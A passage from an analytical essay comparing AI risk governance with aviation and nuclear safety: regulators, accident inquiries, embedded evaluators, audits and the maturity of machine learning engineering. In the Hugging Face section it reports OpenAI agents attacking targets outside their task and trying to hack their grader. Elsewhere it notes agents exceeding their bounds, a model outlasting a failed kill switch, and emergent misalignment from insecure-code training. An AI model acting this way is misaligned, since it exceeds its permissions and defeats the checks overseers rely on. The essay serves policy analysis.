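In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. One of their main concerns was independence. If an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. But a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If success at one step guaranteed success at all the others, the attack would succeed 50 percent of the time. Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by asking for the probability of each step given success at the one before. Representing all the connections is much harder, because ten quantities have 45 pairs.

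Checking the results is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood risk model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. The models also cover only selected scenarios, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of them give a lower bound on the total risk. But the estimate for any one scenario could be too high. Murray and colleagues, for example, assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities and that defenders would not improve.

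Simulated experts also introduce a common-cause problem. If a language model is wrong about what language models can do, it may make the same mistake when it estimates the danger from them, and giving it five personas will not produce five independent estimates. One remedy from the workshop is to build several risk models with different assumptions. These may give different totals for the damage but the same answer about which defence would prevent most of it.

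Murray and colleagues argue that even doubtful numbers are useful, because experts can see exactly where they disagree. They also point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. Both are sound reasons to continue the research. But nuclear engineers could combine expert judgement with measured failure rates for pumps and valves, and the Lewis group still found that the engineers had greatly understated their uncertainty.

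Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, have a more basic objection. They accuse AI companies of borrowing the language of safety engineering without its rigour, and worry especially about military uses. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate for a particular use, and engineers try to show that a system stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to set the target. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that promises to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" neither define the term nor set a numerical limit.

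The complaint about definitions is too sweeping. Anthropic's first scaling policy, for example, defined a catastrophe roughly as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a risk threshold must also state the highest acceptable probability of such a disaster, and the criticism is right about that part. Murray and colleagues, who are trying to supply such probabilities, agree that thresholds based on capabilities do not measure risk.

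The other part of the charge is that companies are deciding for themselves how much danger the public should accept, and better estimates would not answer it. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI companies have mainly governed themselves. Starr had himself worked to commercialise nuclear power, so a limit can have value even if someone in the industry proposed it, but the public still needs a way to accept or reject it.

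Experts' estimates are probably good enough for choosing between two defences, because an error that affects both equally does not change which is better. But they cannot show that a risk is below a strict limit, such as Buhl and colleagues' one in 10 million per year. A California law, SB 53, now sets part of a threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers of frontier models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but the developers still decide what probability of such an event is acceptable.

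## Regulators, accident investigation and independent review

In aviation and nuclear power, a government agency, not the company that builds the product, makes the final decision on how much risk is acceptable. Other outsiders investigate accidents and inspect plants. By December 2026, AI developers had given some outsiders access, but mostly on terms the developers chose.

### Permission before operation

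An American utility can't start a new reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed it, and an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved the design. Either agency can withdraw its permission later. The company has to supply the evidence of safety, because the reactor stays off without it. Without licensing, somebody else has to show that the product is dangerous, often after it has hurt people.

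A developer that holds back its own product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, may lose customers to a reckless rival that it can't restrain, whereas a licensing rule binds both companies.

### Accidents and near misses

Under an international agreement, the sole purpose of an air-accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Congress separated it in the 1970s from the Transportation Department, which includes the aviation regulator, the FAA, so that it could criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. The NTSB can subpoena records. Manufacturers and airlines help to establish the facts, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. Nobody can use its report as evidence in a claim for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. The NTSB can't order changes,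 but the Transportation Department has to answer its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal.

Near misses are much more common than accidents, and investigators can learn the same lessons from them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

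Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. No single airline could replace the system, because each sees only its own near misses.

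### Inspection by other operators

The nuclear industry learned the same lesson at Three Mile Island in 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio and the operators had misread the situation in much the same way, but nobody had passed on an effective warning. Later that year, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

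INPO sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. The inspectors have run reactors, so they know where operators tend to cut corners. Utilities accept the scrutiny partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

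The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a harsh assessment of its senior management, and the chief executive retired soon afterwards.

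*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines industry groups in aviation and nuclear power and concludes that these groups were key to improving safety. It argues that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise, and it makes five recommendations to such groups and two to national regulators. Peach Bottom supports a narrower version of the paper's conclusion, because INPO found the problem but the owner made serious changes only after the regulator had shut the plant.

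### Engineers who sign

A licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the structural drawings for most public buildings in the United States. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A late change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineers had approved the change without checking the calculation. Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers.

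Licensed engineers have a strong reason to refuse to sign a bad design, because they could lose their licence. Their refusal is also harder for a manager to overrule, since any other licensed engineer who signed would run the same risk. But most US states exempt engineers who design manufactured products for their employer, so Boeing's engineers did not need state licences to work on the 737 MAX.

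Software engineers rarely have such licences either. The council that sets American licensing exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. OpenAI's training guidelines call for approval by three named leaders, but no outside body could bar those leaders from the profession if they approved something reckless.

### How Boeing came to check Boeing

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has let some company employees approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to its managers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in this part of Boeing.

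The FAA delegated more certification work to Boeing as the company developed the 737 MAX. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported some undue pressure. Several of the employees in this role knew how slowly a test pilot had reacted in the 2012 simulator session but did not tell the FAA.

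Each step had a sensible reason, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and using them saved time. But together they left the FAA with less knowledge of its own and made it depend on people whose careers Boeing controlled. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal for companies to interfere with their work.

Governments that want to check AI models are under even more pressure to delegate, because they have so few experts. In the Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, former White House adviser Dean Ball describes how senior officials dismissed the new head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his hiring in 2026. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI.

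### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he feared that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

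OpenAI investigated and published a report in August. So did METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that had also reviewed its monitoring.

| | Air-accident inquiry in the United States | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A permanent agency, separate from the manufacturer and the regulator | OpenAI investigated itself, alongside two outside organisations |
| Access | The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses | The outsiders needed OpenAI's cooperation |
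| Publication | The NTSB has to publish its findings | All three published, but no law guaranteed an outside report |
| Power to compel change | The NTSB recommends, and the FAA can ground aircraft | Neither outside organisation could order a change or call on a regulator that licensed the agents |

The inquiry was fast, with reports appearing within about six weeks, whereas a final report on an air crash often takes more than a year. Its most serious weakness is access to evidence. Airliners have to carry flight recorders, which investigators can seize, but the records of what AI agents did belong to the company under investigation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR wants investigators to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. Air investigators work in much the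 same way, but METR has no power to require any of this.

The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry and can demand documents. But because it enforces the law, employees may be careful about what they tell it, so it can't replace an investigator that doesn't assign blame.

AI also lacks an equivalent of NASA's reporting system, although there are many incidents to report. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Axios found that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. In another incident that September, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Any company that relies on a similar switch would want to know why that one failed.

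### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to those its own risk assessors have. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain information, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. This is a good safeguard because a company that used redactions to hide bad news would risk exposure.

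METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Others, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company.

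OpenAI promised to match Anthropic, and on 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison has two weaknesses. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. Supervisors can also grow too close to the people they supervise. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks.

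### What an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and assess the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally. Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

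Even a good audit today would not catch a company determined to mislead. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so auditors should state the conditions under which it holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. The same applies to ordinary safety cases, but few AI auditors could rely on a product staying unchanged for as long as an airliner does.

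Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the one Congress set up to oversee corporate auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and the companies they audited, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

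### A standards body and a White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would take on some of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's proposed name and reports that it would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation overseen by a government agency. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the AI companies intend to launch their body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

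Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI safety body that would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, which could duplicate CAISI's work. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

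The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but it has deadlines. After a meeting in December, the White House said that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, also by 31 January. The companies choose their own auditors, so the value of the audits will depend on how much the auditors see and publish.

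### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The code also calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market, but developers don't need the EU's approval before releasing a model.

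California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they need not use any. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying the law to influence AI governance worldwide. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as transparency laws.

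Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI supports two further bills that California's legislature had passed by September. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for the registration and independence of AI auditors. As he describes them, both bills would regulate assessors and auditors, which is useful even before a law requires their checks.

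A legal duty to write a document doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that a company could satisfy the law with one version and follow another in practice. The Nimrod's safety case was a similar paper exercise.

### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), extends this proposal from finished models to how companies train and use them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the essay's five principles.

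| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Regular published reports | Also whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally |
| Testing | By a government agency or authorised private evaluators | By a government agency or licensed private evaluators |
| What the government could block | Release | Release, training or internal use |
| Outsiders inside the company | Not required | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company |
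| Speed | No limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, except for safety work |

The fifth principle would also stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. An expert agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

The June plan resembles aircraft certification, in which the regulator mainly judges a finished design. The November plan is closer to nuclear licensing, in which American utilities have traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. The November plan suits AI better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a check before public release would have come too late.

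According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that these companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. A rating and assignment system would stop them from seeking out a lenient evaluator.

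Amodei's essay calls for outside testing, but in Anthropic's summary of the framework, developers test their own models and an independent evaluator publishes a review of the results. This weakens the comparison with aviation. An evaluator who only reviews the developer's tests may miss whatever they left out, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing's tests.

### Licensing without a standard

Ball objects that nobody knows what a safe frontier model has to do, so there is no standard for licensing one. He says the US government ran into this problem in mid-2026, when an executive order set up voluntary testing that in practice became a system of permission. Officials had Anthropic's model Fable withdrawn from public use, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball argues that officials with no standard to apply will always refuse a general release.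 He also thinks developers learn which safeguards work only by releasing models to many users.

Inspectors without criteria, like those under the steamboat Act of 1838, can refuse everyone or approve everyone, and the public learns little about safety either way. Ball's objection is therefore strong against a yes-or-no licence. It is weaker against a rule that makes developers state a limit on risk and defend it, because a regulator can find flaws in an argument before anyone has agreed on a full technical standard. But the November plan's capability thresholds need figures, so Ball's objection to them holds until an agency can justify some.

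### Who gains from approval

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company was leading the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. According to 李, some in the industry fear that the planned standards body could also shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

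The June plan's size limits answer part of this objection, since a start-up would not need approval. But a company that spent $900 million on research and had little revenue could also train a very powerful model and remain exempt. Raising the limits would protect more small companies but widen this gap. Keeping the incumbents from writing the standard alone would protect newcomers better, which is a reason to prefer a public agency to a body that three of the incumbents founded.

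### Whether volunteers will hold back

Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the law. Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

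Anthropic's conduct supports the case for making waiting periods a legal requirement. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice. But it adopted a waiting period of only 14 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its chief executive wants the law to impose. A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up, so even one that believes in a longer wait has a reason to choose a shorter one until its rivals have to wait too.

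## Has machine learning followed the same stages?

A regulator can make a company wait, but the delay helps only if engineers know what to do with it. Machine learning researchers have publicly debated since 2017 how much engineering knowledge their field has.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made progress in metallurgy and glassmaking, and he thought their approach was good enough for a photo-sharing app. But people had begun to use machine learning in health care and in systems that influence public debate, and he did not want those to depend on methods nobody could explain. He read out an email from an engineer whose model's error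 rate had jumped from under 25 percent to over 99 percent because another team had changed how some underlying software rounded numbers.

MindBlog (2018), reposting a news story from *Science*, quotes François Chollet, also at Google, making a similar complaint that researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells". His example was the learning rate, the step size η in training, which people set by their favourite methods without knowing why one worked better than another. Rahimi's modest remedies were to delete parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each did, and to check whether an improvement in one area had made another worse.

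Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that, historically, inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. For example, people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. His explanation was that theorists rarely study anything complicated until it has practical importance. He also thought insisting on theory did harm. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, even though the networks worked well in many situations.

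LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding, and Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical approaches were important. Rahimi said that the problem was teaching, not theory. He wanted the few people with good intuitions about neural networks to provide simple experiments and theorems so that newcomers could become almost as productive as them. This is very close to Shaw's idea that engineering lets ordinary people do what once required virtuosos.

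LeCun's history is broadly right, and the history of bridges supports it. But it supports inventing things without a theory, while Rahimi was mainly worried about relying on things invented that way. The steam engine is also an awkward example for LeCun. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, but boilers went on killing people for decades because practical knowledge and enforcement were lacking.

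Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a theoretical basis. This comparison favours Rahimi's view, because a cipher can resist everyone who has tried to break it and still fail against the next person. A good record is therefore weak evidence wherever somebody is attacking the system.

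Later work partly supports both men. Rahimi had singled out batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. Its inventors believed that it worked by keeping the distribution of those values stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT made the values unstable again and found that the networks still trained well. They concluded that the technique helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The standard explanation was therefore probably wrong, as Rahimi feared, but engineers had used the method successfully for three years, as LeCun would expect.

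The dispute continues. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports that LeCun later defended "bona fide engineering" again, against a critic who had also used the word "alchemy". Even optimists about theory concede much of Rahimi's description. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that people still discover training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

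### Jordan's missing discipline

In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, compared machine learning with construction before civil engineering was a discipline. People put up buildings and bridges long before anyone had principles for designing them, he wrote, and some collapsed in ways nobody foresaw. Jordan thought society was building large systems out of data, software and people in the same way.

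Jordan's main example was an ultrasound fourteen years earlier that had shown white spots near the heart of his unborn child. A geneticist told the parents that the spots were a marker for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. A further test could show whether the foetus had the syndrome, but had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing it. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade before, on a machine with a lower resolution. He suspected that the newer machine was showing spots that the old one would have missed. The parents declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy.

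The birth doesn't prove Jordan right, because 19 babies in 20 would be healthy even at a risk of 1 in 20. But he did find a real gap, since the hospital was using evidence outside the conditions that had produced it and nobody was responsible for noticing. His argument is in one way stronger than Rahimi's because it doesn't depend on how well anyone understands neural networks, and even with a complete theory of training, the hospital would have had no warning about its new scanner.

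### What practitioners have written down

Some of the missing discipline has since appeared in companies that run machine learning systems every day. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is the future work a team creates by taking a shortcut now. The Google researchers estimated that as little as 5 percent of the code in a mature system might do any learning, while the rest moved data around and connected the parts. They also summed up the side effects of retraining as "changing anything changes everything", and warned that they can spread to any other program that uses the model's output.

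In 2017 Eric Breck and colleagues, also at Google, turned such lessons into a checklist, the ML Test Score. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four totals, so careful data checks cannot make up for a lack of monitoring.

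The travel company Booking.com has a more recent scheme for its hundreds of systems, which Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe. It covers 25 attributes, such as whether the system outperforms a simple baseline and whether a named team maintains it. Each attribute gets a gap g of 0 if the system meets the full requirement, 1 if it meets a minimal one and 2 if it meets neither. The quality score is

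Q = 100 × (1 − Σg / 2N)

where N is the number of attributes. Unlike Breck's minimum, this average can hide a serious fault. A system that nobody had checked for bias, but that was perfect otherwise, would score 96. Booking.com therefore also assigns each system one of five maturity levels, and even the lowest requires a check for bias.

The company requires the highest level only for business-critical systems, such as any that generates more than 1 percent of yearly revenue. Castelli and colleagues intend these levels for large organisations without safety-critical applications. A hospital that used the scheme unchanged could hold a rarely used program for detecting a fatal disease to a lower standard than a popular one for booking appointments.

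### What practitioners do

Field studies suggest that practice lags behind the checklists. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in Europe who had turned experimental models into working products. Data scientists usually experiment in a computational notebook, a document in which they run code piece by piece and look at each result. They might notice, for example, that a column of ages contains negative numbers. Once the same code runs automatically every night, nobody is looking at the results, so engineers have to write a check for each problem a person would have seen. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt" and identified 23 kinds of engineering change that address it, including data checks, modular code and alerts. It is difficult to decide how much effort to put into tests when the technology may soon change.

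Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). They found that 70 percent had met problems in systems already in use, most often declining accuracy. Many still monitored by hand because the automatic tools were too complicated or did not suit the task. A respondent quoted in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) said that test coverage "is simply not a priority" and blamed the pressure to release models quickly.

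*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on products built from general-purpose models. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or on trial. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model exactly as its supplier had trained it. A competent programmer can therefore build a useful product without training a model, so machine learning meets one of the criteria for a mature field, which is that newcomers can do routine work.

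Those programmers find it much harder to show that the product works. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Among the survey respondents who described their methods, 74 percent relied on people to check the outputs. Some answers are slow to verify. For example, a team whose agents helped clinicians get approval from insurers learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

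The teams compensated sensibly. Some gave their agents read-only access, and 68 percent of the surveyed systems took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. But this approach depends on people watching the agents. According to InfoQ, Shaw argues that more automation leaves less opportunity for human oversight and so increases the need for engineering. The data are from 2025, and developers have since let agents work for longer. Pan and colleagues also studied teams whose products had reached users, and recruited many of them through professional contacts, so the average team is probably less careful.

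### Predicting a model before training it

Machine learning has one striking success at predicting the properties of a product before anyone builds it. Simon and colleagues describe how, for models of the same general design, the loss on new data falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version, called a scaling law, in 2022:

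L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the number of weights therefore cuts the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18 percent.

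Designers can use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for that combination. For about the same amount of computing, a model with 70 billion weights could learn from 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla. It did better than Gopher on most tests, scoring 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60 percent on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

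This is real engineering analysis, but it resembles the old rules of proportion for bridges more than Navier's theory of beams. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows this kind of curve or what determines the exponents. Without that knowledge, engineers can't calculate where the rule will stop working. OpenAI had published an earlier scaling law in January 2020 and advised developers to increase model size much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann's group overturned that advice a little over two years later. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the DeepMind fit and found that the published constants did not match the underlying data well.

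### From loss to abilities and behaviour

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict its abilities, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a dangerous skill may affect only a tiny part of it. Abilities can also appear suddenly, or seem to. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it will finish 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 82 percent. Someone who had measured the individual steps could have predicted the jump, but for a new kind of cyberattack nobody knows what all the steps are.

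In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published attempts to use smaller models' results to predict how larger models would perform on particular tasks. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

Forecasters can instead extrapolate abilities over time. METR measures the length of tasks that the best models complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In its January 2026 data, this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply task length by 3.6 and the faster one by 17. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent in a correction, which is small compared with the difference between the two forecasts.

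Behaviour is even harder to predict. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or alarming answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. Developers mostly discover such effects by testing a model they have already trained, which is how OpenAI learned that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor.

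### Measurement, failures and responsibility

Machine learning has good standards for measuring speed. MLPerf, a set of tests run by an industry consortium, specifies a task and a level of quality, and competitors report how long their computers take to train a model that reaches it. Quality is harder to standardise. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by copying the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but their ranking hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but a safety argument usually needs the score itself, which may not hold even for very similar images.

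Records of failure are sparser. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, and nobody publishes how much each system is used, so researchers cannot calculate a failure rate as Langlois and colleagues did for steamboats. Waymo's crashes per mile are an exception, but they cover only driving.

Machine learning practitioners rarely face professional consequences for approving a bad system. Booking.com requires every system to have an owner, which makes a team responsible to its employer, whereas a structural engineer's licence also makes the engineer answerable to the public. A lack of formal education does not seem to be the main problem. In the monitoring survey by Naveed and colleagues, 89 percent of respondents had qualifications in computing or technology, though 53 percent had worked with machine learning systems for three years or less.

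### If the field is simply young

On one reading of this evidence, machine learning is in Shaw's commercial stage and will mature as other fields did. Companies have written checklists and procedures, and research is starting to explain what practitioners already do. Simon and colleagues point to methods that replace some trial and error with calculation by choosing training settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. They also note that many laws of physics began as unexplained regularities, as scaling laws have.

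This reading, like Shaw's model in general, is compatible with almost any delay, but Redwine and Riddle's estimate that a software idea takes 15 to 20 years to reach general use makes it easier to test. In 2015, Sculley's group described the problems of running machine learning in production, so the remedies should become routine between 2030 and 2035. If most teams in 2035 still have no test tasks with known answers and find out how a model behaves only after training it, the field's youth will no longer be a good explanation.

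### If its parts have matured unevenly

Another reading is that machine learning is several activities at different stages, as Gibbs found for software in 1994.

| Activity | Nearest stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the size and data of a large model | Between commercial practice and engineering | A formula predicts the loss, but nobody can derive it |
| Running recommendation or fraud-detection systems | Commercial practice | Companies have checklists, owners and routine experiments |
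| Building agents from a supplier's model | Between craft and commercial practice | 79 percent of the systems surveyed by Pan and colleagues use prompts that people wrote by hand, some with a model's help |
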